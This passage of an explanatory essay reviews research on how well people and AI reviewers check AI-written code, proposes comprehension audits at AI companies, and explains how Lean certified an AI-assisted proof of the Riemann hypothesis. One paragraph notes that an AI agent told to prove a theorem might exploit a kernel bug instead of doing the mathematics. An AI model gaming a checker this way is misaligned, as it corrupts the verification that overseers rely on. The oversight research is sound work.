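The share of requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly. It should have risen if weaker review had let many more bugs through. Within a week of merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after merging other changes. They were also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature, so the extra bug fixes seem to reflect busier developers rather than AI-written changes that needed more fixing.

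Reviewers checked AI-written code at least as closely as other code. Among requests by the same developer in the same month, and after adjusting for size, AI-written ones drew about 9% more human comments and were just as likely to get a human review. This is consistent with the overall decline, because reviewers were commenting on a smaller share of all requests, whether or not AI wrote them.

He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. The AI reviewers may have caught much of what people no longer looked for. Some of the comments people stopped making may also have been about style, which matters less than whether the code works.

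But a revert happens only after someone notices a problem. A security hole can go unnoticed for years, and the study ended the month the company reached its target. Reverts can also become a smaller share of requests while growing in number. The researchers estimate that, at the April 2026 level of AI use, each developer submitted 1.4 times as many reverts as without AI, and 1.8 times as many requests overall. Bug fixes rose to 2.6 times the level without AI, but the researchers didn't have the company's bug reports, so they can't tell whether those fixes were for old bugs or new ones. Their test for follow-up fixes also missed any made by a colleague or more than two weeks later.

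None of these measures shows whether anyone still understands the code. Developers need to understand it when something breaks, but a system can run well for months before they find out that nobody understands it.

This was one company with generous AI budgets and many new projects, so other companies may see less growth in output and less pressure on reviewers.

### What reviewers say about their own work

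*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large multinational software company and interviewed 24 more. About a third said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted to. Among those who had reviewed code before AI tools arrived, 47% said this now happened more often and 19% said less often. One interviewee said hurried colleagues "want an approval, they don't want a review".

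Reviewers also get less help from authors than they used to. 49% of them said it had become more common for an author to be unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% said it had become less common. One interviewee asked a colleague why they had done something and was told that "AI just did this and I left it like that". A judge has the same problem with a clerk who has only edited an AI draft. The reviewer can still ask the AI, but then has to check its answer too.

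Only 9% of the people invited took the survey. Those who were struggling may have been more willing to answer, or too busy to respond. Some answers were encouraging. Respondents were less likely than before to find descriptions missing context they needed, and 71% said their reviews now focused more on design and purpose. If AI reliably handles small errors, that may be a good use of their time.

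*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of requests from AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. The requests hadn't become smaller, and approval of human-written requests in the same projects fell over the period. The study suggests reviewers were approving out of habit. They may also have learned which agents to trust, or how to get better code from them. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers would need to know how many approved requests were faulty.

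Public projects give a broader but less clear picture. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of requests with no detectable AI involvement, roughly the same share as in early 2024. The rate for AI-written requests was typically eight percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more contributors. For accounts that submitted very large numbers of requests, usually with automation, the share that people reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to under 30% by mid-2026.

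Human comments per thousand lines fell much more, to 36% of the early-2024 rate for AI-written requests and 46% for the others. Bodkin and colleagues see this as a sign of declining attention. However, the typical regular contributor was submitting 2.8 times as much code, so reviewers who wrote the same number of comments as before would produce a rate of about 36%. As at the customer-support company, the most likely explanation is that a roughly fixed amount of human attention was spread over more code. The decline for requests without detectable AI is harder to interpret, because some of those authors probably used AI that left no trace.

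Many projects try to protect reviewers' time with rules for authors. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that the practitioners didn't reject requests just because AI had written them. They wanted a limited change, a reason for it, evidence of testing, and a person who would answer questions and look after the code later. When these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, a burden the researchers call "reviewability debt". The remedy that reviewers in Newman's survey most often named as helpful was for authors to check their own requests before asking for review. This moves some of the checking to the person who chose to generate the code, who can generate less of it if checking takes too long.

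### AI reviewers

AI can review a request within minutes for very little money. In an experiment in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), reviews by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost about nine cents each, but what the reviews miss is more important.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on real bugs that developers had found and fixed in public projects. The AI saw the proposed code change that had introduced each bug, but wasn't told that it contained one. The best system identified 71.9% of the bugs in its first five comments, up from 47.7% for the best system five months earlier. It missed about a fifth of the bugs that human reviewers had caught, but found 64% of those that people had discovered only after the code was merged. On public code, people and AI therefore seem likely to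 catch more bugs together than either would alone. Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on one company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project.

Shen and colleagues used harder cases. They gave three Claude models 90 AI-written changes to review. All had passed a standard set of tests, but 55 were wrong by stricter standards. Even at the highest effort setting in the experiment, Opus 5.5 accepted 45% of the wrong changes. This may overstate how often it erred, because for 32 of the 55, the original bug report may not have required what the stricter test checked. The models wrongly rejected changes in only 27 of 315 reviews of correct changes.

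An AI reviewer with these error rates is much more useful for directing human attention than for replacing it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are faulty, and the AI flags 55% of the faulty ones and 10% of the sound ones. People who check only the 145 flagged requests will see 55 faulty ones, compared with about 15 in a random 145. But if everyone treats the AI's approval as final, the other 45 faulty requests go through without a human check. The company could estimate how many it was missing by having people check a random sample of unflagged requests.

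AI reviews can help less in practice. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which they led expert developers to find additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved them no time. In Newman's survey, 78% of respondents thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews, but those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume, perhaps because people with the longest queues are the most likely to try AI.

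### When the reviewer shares the author's mistakes

Using a second AI to check the first works best if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each of two AI reviewers misses 30% of bugs. If their misses are independent, together they will miss only 9%. If they miss the same bugs, they will still miss 30%, and the second review will make people more confident without finding any more bugs.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI author and an AI reviewer from the same model family are likely to share blind spots, because they have similar designs and training. It adds that a reviewer with no separate statement of what the code should do can only compare the code with itself. For example, a shop may want to give customers 30 days to return goods, but the AI may write code that allows 30 working days. If the description and the tests also refer to working days, everything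 in the request is consistent, and only someone who knows what the shop wanted will notice the mistake.

An AI reviewer can have this problem even when it uses a different model. Yang and colleagues found cases in which AI reviewers accepted misleading descriptions or comments in the code. A specification written by a person, or tests that the code's author didn't write, would give the AI something independent to check the code against. In some cases a machine-checked proof can establish that the code meets the specification, but a person still has to decide whether the specification is right.

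Nobody knows how much the blind spots overlap. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) explains that public records can't answer this because they rarely show which model wrote or reviewed a pull request, or which pull requests were faulty. It proposes planting known bugs in realistic pull requests and comparing reviewers that use the model that wrote the code, a related model and an unrelated one. A company could run this test on its own code.

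### When a detailed record makes an AI too suspicious

AI reviewers can also waste human attention by rejecting good work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked five language models to check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements, using real customer reviews as evidence. Some recommendations came with an account of how another AI had supposedly verified them, ranging from a short summary to a detailed walkthrough of each requirement.

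The researchers thought a thorough-looking record might make a model miss errors, much as written reasons made evaluators at Solve more likely to go along with the AI. They also thought it might make the model more suspicious by giving it more claims to doubt. The models caught almost every error regardless of the record, but more elaborate records made some of them far more likely to reject correct recommendations. The worst affected, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no record and 96% with the most elaborate one. It was also almost equally confident in its mistaken rejections and its correct acceptances, so nobody could have used its confidence to filter out the false alarms. Two Claude models showed no clear change.

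Many of the false alarms occurred because the customer reviews in the evidence weren't labeled by restaurant, so the models couldn't confirm the claims in the record. When the researchers added labels, Qwen's false-alarm rate with the most elaborate record fell from 96% to 65%. Even then, three of the models rejected more correct work when the records were longer, partly because they treated a requirement that no review confirmed as one the restaurant had failed.

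The study used only 19 tasks, none of them about code, and the evidence against each wrong answer was always visible. A detailed record might still hide an error that is harder to find. But a company that adds AI reviewers should measure their false alarms as well as their misses, since a person may have to check each false alarm, which takes up time the AI was supposed to save.

### Asking people to explain what they approved

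Reviewing every request may become impossible, and AI reviewers miss a lot. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which check the people as well as the code. They designed the audits for leading AI companies, where AI writes most new code and a mistake could end up in the next model. They quote an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

The audits build on a proposal by Lin and colleagues, also from 2026, for a minimum threshold of human understanding below which oversight becomes empty. Lin and colleagues suggest testing people periodically without AI. Bodkin and colleagues add independent auditors and a rule about what happens when people fail:

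1. Auditors with enough expertise to follow the work learn the company's systems and then monitor what its teams produce.
2. They pick a contribution, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They may choose at random or because of a warning sign, such as a team whose output has tripled while its review comments have dwindled. They study it without telling the team.
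3. They call the people responsible to a meeting at short notice. For up to about 90 minutes, the team explains what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse the work or answer questions.
4. The auditors give a pass, a conditional pass or a fail. For each important aspect, at least one person must be able to answer. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field often can't.
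5. After a fail, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the contribution, including for internal use, until the team shows that it understands the work. The team can appeal, but the pause normally continues in the meantime. Repeated failures can cost a department its permission to release anything.

The paper includes an invented example, drafted by Claude and edited by the researchers. A team has built a system that tests different versions of a model and automatically promotes the best one. An auditor asks what happens if a test run stops early, and the team leader says the system would exclude it. A colleague checks the code and finds that the system actually fills in the missing scores with the median from other runs, so an unfinished run could win. A person had reviewed every pull request, and all the automatic tests had passed. The team fails the audit because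 nobody knew how an important part of its own system worked.

An audit tests whether someone understands the work, not whether the work is right. In a second invented example, an engineer reruns a test that gave an odd result and reports the new figure without a good reason. He passes the audit, with advice to be more careful, because he can describe what he did and admits what he doesn't know. Companies would therefore still need code review and testing to find errors.

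### Cost, sampling and gaming

Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a trial of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 auditor hours (including monitoring) and seven staff hours per audit. If a company produced 2,000 contributions every three months, auditing all of them would require almost 190 full-time auditors, and AI companies are competing to hire people with the same skills. The auditors therefore have to check a sample of the contributions.

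If teams would fail a share f of all audits, and the auditors choose n contributions at random, then

Chance of finding at least one failure = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. With a rate of 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. These figures assume that auditors recognise every team that doesn't understand its work. If they recognise only 70% of those teams, a 25% failure rate requires 24 audits instead of 17. A company that passed all 22 audits in the trial could still have a failure rate of up to about 13%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

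A small sample can reveal a widespread loss of understanding, but it will miss most individual cases. In the company with 2,000 contributions and a 25% failure rate, people wouldn't understand 500 of them, and 17 random audits would find about four. Most of the benefit of auditing would have to come from how the company responded to the results and from people preparing in case they were audited. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

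Teams might try to pass the audit by cramming. The short notice makes this harder, and auditors can ask follow-up questions and look for evidence that the team understood the work when it approved it. Some cramming would do good, since a person who studies the code the night before learns more about it. But the team would still have approved the code before understanding it, and may do the same with next month's work.

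Pressure on the auditors may be harder to prevent. An outside firm that depends on an AI company for income or access has a reason to be lenient, especially since only a few such companies could hire it. Bodkin and colleagues suggest having someone other than the audited company choose the auditors. They also want a failed audit to carry no personal penalty, so that people answer honestly. That would protect an employee's performance review, but it can't remove the pressure from colleagues whose release would be stopped by a failed audit.

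All of this is still a proposal that nobody has tried at a leading AI company, and the suggested trial wouldn't stop any work. The researchers acknowledge that if the trial found no gaps in understanding, they couldn't tell whether the staff understood everything or the audit had missed the gaps. The auditors could partly resolve this by also questioning some people about work they had no part in, since a useful audit should fail most of them.

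## A proof of 17 million lines that no one had to read

A comprehension audit requires engineers to explain work they have approved. In November 2026, mathematicians accepted a proof that nobody, including the person who released it, could yet explain in full.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function takes complex numbers, which correspond to points on a plane. Its value is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. The hypothesis is that all the other points lie on one vertical line, where the real part of the number is ½. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that the hypothesis implies the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

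On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The release consisted of a four-page note and 17,374,215 lines of computer code, according to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Fukui, 2026), a history of how mathematicians come to accept proofs. The note doesn't contain the proof. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument, and thought it wrong to post an enormous, unreadable document. No journal had refereed the proof, but the next day the people who maintain the software that checks such code announced that they had "full confidence" in it.

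In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. After years of work, a journal's referees were reportedly 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check all the computations. Hales then led a project to write the proof in a form that a computer could check. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), that project took about 20 work-years, whereas in 2026 Claude wrote a checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

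### How Lean checks a proof

Alpöge's code is in Lean, a language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Mejari, Piga and Forgione (2026), in *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*, introduce it with an example much like this one:

```
example (x : ℝ) (h : x < 1) : 0 < 1 - x := by
  rw [sub_pos]
  exact h
```

The first line is the formal statement that for any real number x, if x is less than 1 (an assumption labelled h), then 1 − x is greater than 0. The other two lines are the proof. `sub_pos` is a fact from Mathlib, Lean's public library, that a − b is greater than 0 exactly when b is less than a. The first line of the proof uses this fact to turn the goal into "x is less than 1". The second line proves that goal with h, which is the same statement. If h were only the assumption that x is less than 2, Lean would reject the last line, however well anyone argued for it.

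Lean expands these short commands into a full record of the logical steps and passes the record to its kernel, a small program that checks whether each step follows the rules of logic. Users therefore have to trust the kernel and the axioms, the statements Lean accepts without proof, but not whoever wrote the proof or the AI that helped. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms.

An author can also leave a gap by writing `sorry`, a placeholder that closes any goal without proving it. Lean displays a warning, and the placeholder appears in the list of axioms the theorem depends on, which anyone can print with one command.

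### From release to certification in a day

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib. It fits on two lines and says that if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is ½. The checkers had to establish that Alpöge's files proved exactly this. They did so in four steps:

1. They rebuilt the files. Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 of them without an error on the day of the release, according to the log in Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Dozens of other people did the same.
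2. They listed the axioms. The proof depended only on the three standard ones, so it contained no `sorry` and no extra assumption.
3. They compared the statements. In 17 million lines, an author could redefine a term so that "the Riemann hypothesis" meant something easier. Volunteers therefore wrote a separate file that took the statement straight from Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
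4. They ran several independent checkers on an exported copy of the proof. The copy was inert data, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere with the result.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published at 13:55 on 21 November. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that separate checks at the University of Waterloo also found no errors.

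The fourth step guards against mistakes in the kernel. In August 2026 Lean's developers dealt with bugs that could have let a false proof through. De Moura (2026) writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very good at finding such flaws. An agent told to prove something might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that this danger has so far been theoretical, since no agent seems to have tried it without being asked.

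One of the checkers, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both con-leche and that proof, under heavy supervision by Joachim Breitner, so the same family of AI models produced the Riemann proof and one of the programs that checked it. This is less worrying than relying on an AI reviewer's opinion of some code, because Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof. Two older checkers by other programmers, nanoda and lean4lean, also accepted the Riemann proof, so a false proof would have had to get past them as well.

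The versions of con-leche and its sister program that came with Lean at the time neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because they didn't support one type of object in it. Lean4lean reached its step limit on five files, and accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

### Why the argument's difficulty hardly affects the cost

On a large computer, Con-leche checked 1,468,418 definitions and theorems in three minutes and 15 seconds, or about 7,500 a second. A person who spent ten seconds on each of the 17 million lines would need 24 years of full-time work and would probably understand very little of what they had read.

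A mathematician who referees a proof has to follow its ideas, so an unfamiliar or difficult argument takes longer to check. The kernel only compares each step with the rules. In the toy proof, it confirms that "x is less than 1" matches "x is less than 1", and it checks each step of the Riemann proof the same way, whether the step is original or routine. The amount of computation depends on the number and size of the steps. Written reasons, by contrast, often take longest to check when the matter is hardest to judge.

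Schiller (2026), in *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, rebuilt the files in 52 hours on a machine with 20 processor cores. But anyone who can rent such a machine can repeat the whole check without a degree in number theory, and the kernel checks every step regardless of workload.

Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is right, all that matters in theory is that a proof exists. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines. Six checkers had accepted the new version by the following day, and nobody had to compare it with the old one line by line.

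### Whether the statement means what people think

Fukui distinguishes several jobs that referees used to do together. One is judging correctness, meaning whether the proof establishes the formal statement, and the kernel now does this. Another is judging fidelity, meaning whether the formal statement matches what people mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Software can confirm that two formal statements are identical, but a person has to decide whether either one expresses the idea.

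Mathematicians nearly got the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis wrong. An early version did not exclude s = 1, where the zeta function goes to infinity and has no value. A function in Lean must return something for every input, so the library gives it an arbitrary value there, much as Lean defines any number divided by zero to be zero. If that value had happened to be zero, s = 1 would have counted as a zero of the function away from the line. The formal statement would then have been false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers, and an AI could have disproved it very quickly.

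Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg noticed the problem. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) calculated that the value at s = 1 is about −0.98, so the early version was safe by luck. The current version explicitly excludes s = 1.

People found and fixed this flaw before Alpöge's proof existed, and Fukui calls those who wrote and checked the definition the proof's effective referees. They had to check a few lines and the definitions those lines depend on, and they had no stake in whether a particular proof succeeded. A statement deserves more suspicion when the same person or AI both writes and proves it.

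### The charge that the proof was a tautology

Shortly after the release, a critic named Nielsen argued that the proof was empty. One condition in the files has a name that suggests a geometric requirement, but it is defined as "True", so everything satisfies it. Nielsen concluded that the code certified only that the Riemann hypothesis equals itself.

Schiller tested this by tracing all 1,478,219 definitions, theorems and other items that the final theorem refers to, directly or indirectly. Nielsen was right that the condition is always true and that the proof uses it. But the final theorem is still Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis, with no conditions attached. Schiller gives a toy version in which a certificate has two parts, the statement "True" and the statement that 5 = 2 + 3. The first part is useless, but it doesn't invalidate the second.

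The trivial definition would have mattered if it had been in the statement. For example, Lean would accept a one-line proof of "if a number is both above 3 and below 3, then the Riemann hypothesis holds", because no number meets the condition, but the theorem would be worthless. A reader looking for this kind of trick therefore needs to study the statement and its definitions, and can ignore the other 17 million lines.

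Nielsen's observation does matter to anyone who wants to know why the hypothesis is true, because a condition that is always true explains nothing. Schiller could not find the proof's key step, and described the proof as accepted by the kernel but "not understood".

### What is still missing

Refereeing a proof includes understanding it, which people must still do without Lean's help. By 22 November Michael Rubinstein had drafted a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The guide, which is still a draft, derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to 13 further claims, none of which it proves outright. Three mathematicians have proposed a public collaboration whose goals include a proof that people can read.

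This gap is less dangerous than it would be at a software company, because a theorem doesn't need maintenance. It mostly hurts future mathematics. Fukui calls it an "understanding debt", because someone has to understand why a method works before they can use it on another problem. An AI might be able to do that too, but then people would understand even less about how the results fit together.

Alpöge would probably fail a test of whether he understands parts of his own proof, but the theorem would still be true. In nearly all the other cases in this series, from denied claims to bail decisions, a reviewer who can't follow the reasons has no other way to find out whether the decision is right.

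### What a green tick can hide

Most machine-checked work has had much less scrutiny than the Riemann proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI, many of them with Lean code. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard reports that for around 38 of 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. For example, one paper claims to settle a conjecture from 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved more, but someone who heard that the paper "comes with Lean code" might easily assume that a computer had checked the conjecture.

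Buzzard also gives a two-line statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but it is false because it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody can therefore prove it by legitimate means. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is worse, because the proof succeeds and nothing looks wrong.

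An expert can spot the zero in seconds, but other statements depend on far more code. The company Axiom announced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to hundreds of articles. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from a library written by an AI. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right, since a false version would have been impossible to prove. That is decent evidence, though it can't rule out a version that is true but weaker than the real theorem.

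Different faults call for different tests.

| Fault | How people can find it |
|---|---|
| The author left a gap with `sorry` or added an assumption | Print the list of axioms |
| The code proves a different theorem from the one announced | Compare it with a statement that someone else wrote |
| A definition is wrong | Have experts read it, try it on simple cases, and prove known consequences from it |
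| The kernel has a bug | Run independently written checkers |

The first and last tests are nearly automatic. The third can take experts weeks, but there are ways to make it easier. According to Fukui, Sutherland connected Alpöge's theorem to inequalities about whole numbers that don't mention the zeta function's zeros. Mathematicians already knew these inequalities were equivalent to the hypothesis, so connecting the theorem to them would probably have exposed a faulty definition of the zeta function.

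The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends treating unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious, which means using the strictest checks. It also warns that Lean can't check whether a statement is the intended one. Checking the statements could itself become a bottleneck. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), two engineers describe leaving AI agents to do research for a few weeks. They found no major error in what they had checked, and some results had machine-checked proofs, but they estimate that a full review would take them months.

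### A benefit rule, half of which a computer can check

This kind of check works for a public decision if the rule is precise, its terms have agreed definitions, and the facts are on record. Tax calculations, pension entitlements and filing deadlines mostly meet these conditions, but judgments about medical necessity or whether a defendant will flee do not.

Many rules are a mixture. Suppose a claimant receives £400 a month, minus 55p for every £1 she earns above £300, provided she makes a "reasonable effort to find work". The arithmetic is easy to formalise. If E is her monthly earnings, then

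Award = max(0, 400 − 0.55 × max(0, E − 300))

Someone who earns £500 receives £290. The agency could publish this formula and require a machine-checked proof that its software pays the amount the formula gives for every possible E. The proof would cover every claimant, including those who never appeal. The agency could also prove that nobody is worse off for earning more, because each extra £1 earned reduces the award by at most 55p.

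The formula still needs a definition of monthly earnings. One option is to count whatever arrives in the calendar month. A claimant paid £250 every four weeks usually gets the full £400, but once a year two paydays fall in the same month, which raises her earnings to £500 and cuts her award to £290. If the agency averaged her pay over the year, she would earn about £271 a month and lose nothing. Software using either definition could have a flawless proof. As with the zeta function at s = 1, the problem is a case that whoever wrote the definition may not have considered. But anyone can read the definition and object to it before the first payment.

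The proof also assumes the recorded earnings are correct. If an employer reports £600 when the employee earned £500, the software will apply the rules correctly but produce the wrong award.

"Reasonable effort to find work" is much harder to formalise. The agency might require ten applications a week. A claimant who uses AI to send 12 careless applications in an hour would then pass, and one who sends four careful ones while looking after a sick parent would fail. A threshold of four would pass both, along with anyone who sends four careless ones. The agency could add an exception for carers, but would then have to define a carer and decide how many hours of care excuse how many applications. People can reasonably disagree about each of these choices. Lawmakers often choose a word like "reasonable" so that an official can consider circumstances they didn't foresee, and a fixed definition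 removes that discretion. The kernel could confirm that the software applied the ten-application rule correctly, but not that ten was a fair number. Similarly, a proof that Cigna's software matched its codes correctly would not have helped the patient with bone pain.

The agency could instead leave the phrase undefined and have an official answer yes or no. The software would then prove only that *if* the claimant made a reasonable effort, the award is £290. Fukui, a psychiatrist, got a result of this form when he tried to prove that a certain kind of magic square is impossible. Lean accepted his argument on one condition, which he had to write out as a separate claim, and only then did he see that his 60-page manuscript had never proved it. A conditional proof would similarly show the official and the claimant which question a person still had to answer.

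A proof would also save reviewers time. In the invented office, a real check takes ten minutes. If six of those minutes go on arithmetic that a proof makes unnecessary, coverage rises from 10% to 25%. The agency could avoid even that work by adopting the ten-application rule, and every decision would then come with a valid proof.

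## Testing the reviewers: airport screening and veterans' appeals

Unlike a proof checker, people check less carefully after hundreds of correct cases in a row. An agency that leaves "reasonable effort" to an official's judgement therefore needs to know how many errors the official misses, which the override rate doesn't measure. The agency can find out by planting errors, as airports do, or by asking experts to re-examine a random sample of decisions, as a US appeals board for veterans did for nearly 15 years.

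### Why people miss rare errors

People can stop watching a machine properly within about 20 minutes. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to notice when it missed one. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people with the variable one.

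When monitoring was their only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. They could do the work, but when they had other tasks, they seem to have focused on the ones that plainly needed attention. An official who reviews AI decisions between phone calls and interviews is in much the same position as the people who also had to steer.

Rare errors are harder to catch, even when searching is a person's only task. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures somewhat like baggage X-rays missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Fleck and Mitroff report these figures in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* and test a possible explanation. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among photographs of other objects, and let half of them press a key to reverse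 their previous answer.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Many of the misses were slips, in which people noticed the tool only after pressing the usual "no". They spent less than three seconds on each picture, whereas a radiologist typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan, so slips probably matter less in hospitals. Slips could matter a lot in an office where reviewers approve AI recommendations with one click. Such an office could hold each approval for ten minutes so that the reviewer can take it back.

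Radiologists work more slowly, but they also miss a larger share of cancers when cancer is rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe planted mammograms in a clinic's normal queue. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in that queue, compared with 12% of the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from harmless items did not reliably fall. Professionals and novices did not reliably differ. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average may be too high, but the direction is clear.

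Reviewers are partly right to want more evidence when errors are rare. Suppose a warning sign appears in 80% of wrong decisions and 5% of correct ones. A decision with the sign is wrong 80% of the time if the AI is wrong in 20% of cases, but only 14% of the time if the AI is wrong in 1% of cases. In the second case, a reviewer who ignores the sign will usually be right.

Improving an AI system can therefore cause reviewers to miss a larger share of its errors, though the public still gains overall because fewer errors remain. At the miss rates from 2005, reviewing 1,000 decisions would leave 35 errors if the system were wrong half the time, and three if it were wrong 1% of the time. But a manager who had measured the reviewers while errors were common would expect fewer than one error to remain in the second case.

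How rarely a kind of error occurs also affects whether reviewers catch it. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players search for illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A benefits officer who corrects arithmetic errors every day may still overlook the one file in a thousand where the AI has confused two people with the same name.

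### False weapons in real bags

Real bombs and guns are so rare in passengers' bags that an airport can't judge its screeners by how many they find. Many airports therefore use threat image projection. The software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the picture of a real bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button, and the software immediately reveals whether it added the item. If it did, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. Otherwise, staff inspect the bag further.

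Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether the resulting scores predict how well screeners detect real prohibited items. They analysed almost 1.2 million projected images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through security. Screeners with higher scores were more likely to find the real items. Overall, screeners found 79% of the real items, a smaller share than of the projected ones, so a screener's score probably overstates how many real items they would find.

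Scoring individual screeners takes a lot of data. On average, a screener had to see 125 projected images before the scores could support a rough comparison between groups. Before sending someone for retraining based on a score, an airport should have data from at least 214 images, and ideally 481. The average screener saw 345 in six months. Scores also rose over the four years, which made good and very good screeners harder to tell apart. The screeners may have become better at the job or more familiar with the images.

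Projected weapons may also keep screeners alert. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found higher detection in airports with the system than in those without it. In the paper's own experiments, students searched for rare letters among similar shapes. In one, 81 students found 69% of the rare letters in an ordinary block and 74% when the researchers mixed in extra ones. The extra letters helped even when students got no feedback, probably by making the targets seem more common.

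The benefit did not extend to other targets. When every extra letter was a T, students became better at finding Ts but not Os. Extras also made up a quarter of the searches in that block, a much larger share than at an airport.

Other studies are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried seven ways to reduce misses of rare targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. These bursts also produced more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Planting test cases costs less than employing a second reader, but the evidence that it measures attention is stronger than the evidence that it sustains attention.

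### Planted errors in a queue of AI decisions

An organisation could plant errors among AI decisions in much the same way. It would take closed cases with known answers, make the AI's recommendation or reasons wrong, and add the cases to the reviewers' queue. If reviewers properly check every case, the share of planted errors they catch estimates their detection rate. If they properly check only some cases, it estimates the share of cases they check multiplied by their detection rate in those cases, which is the figure that matters to applicants.

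Suppose reviewers who check every case catch 26 of 40 planted errors, a detection rate of 65%. The usual 95% margin is

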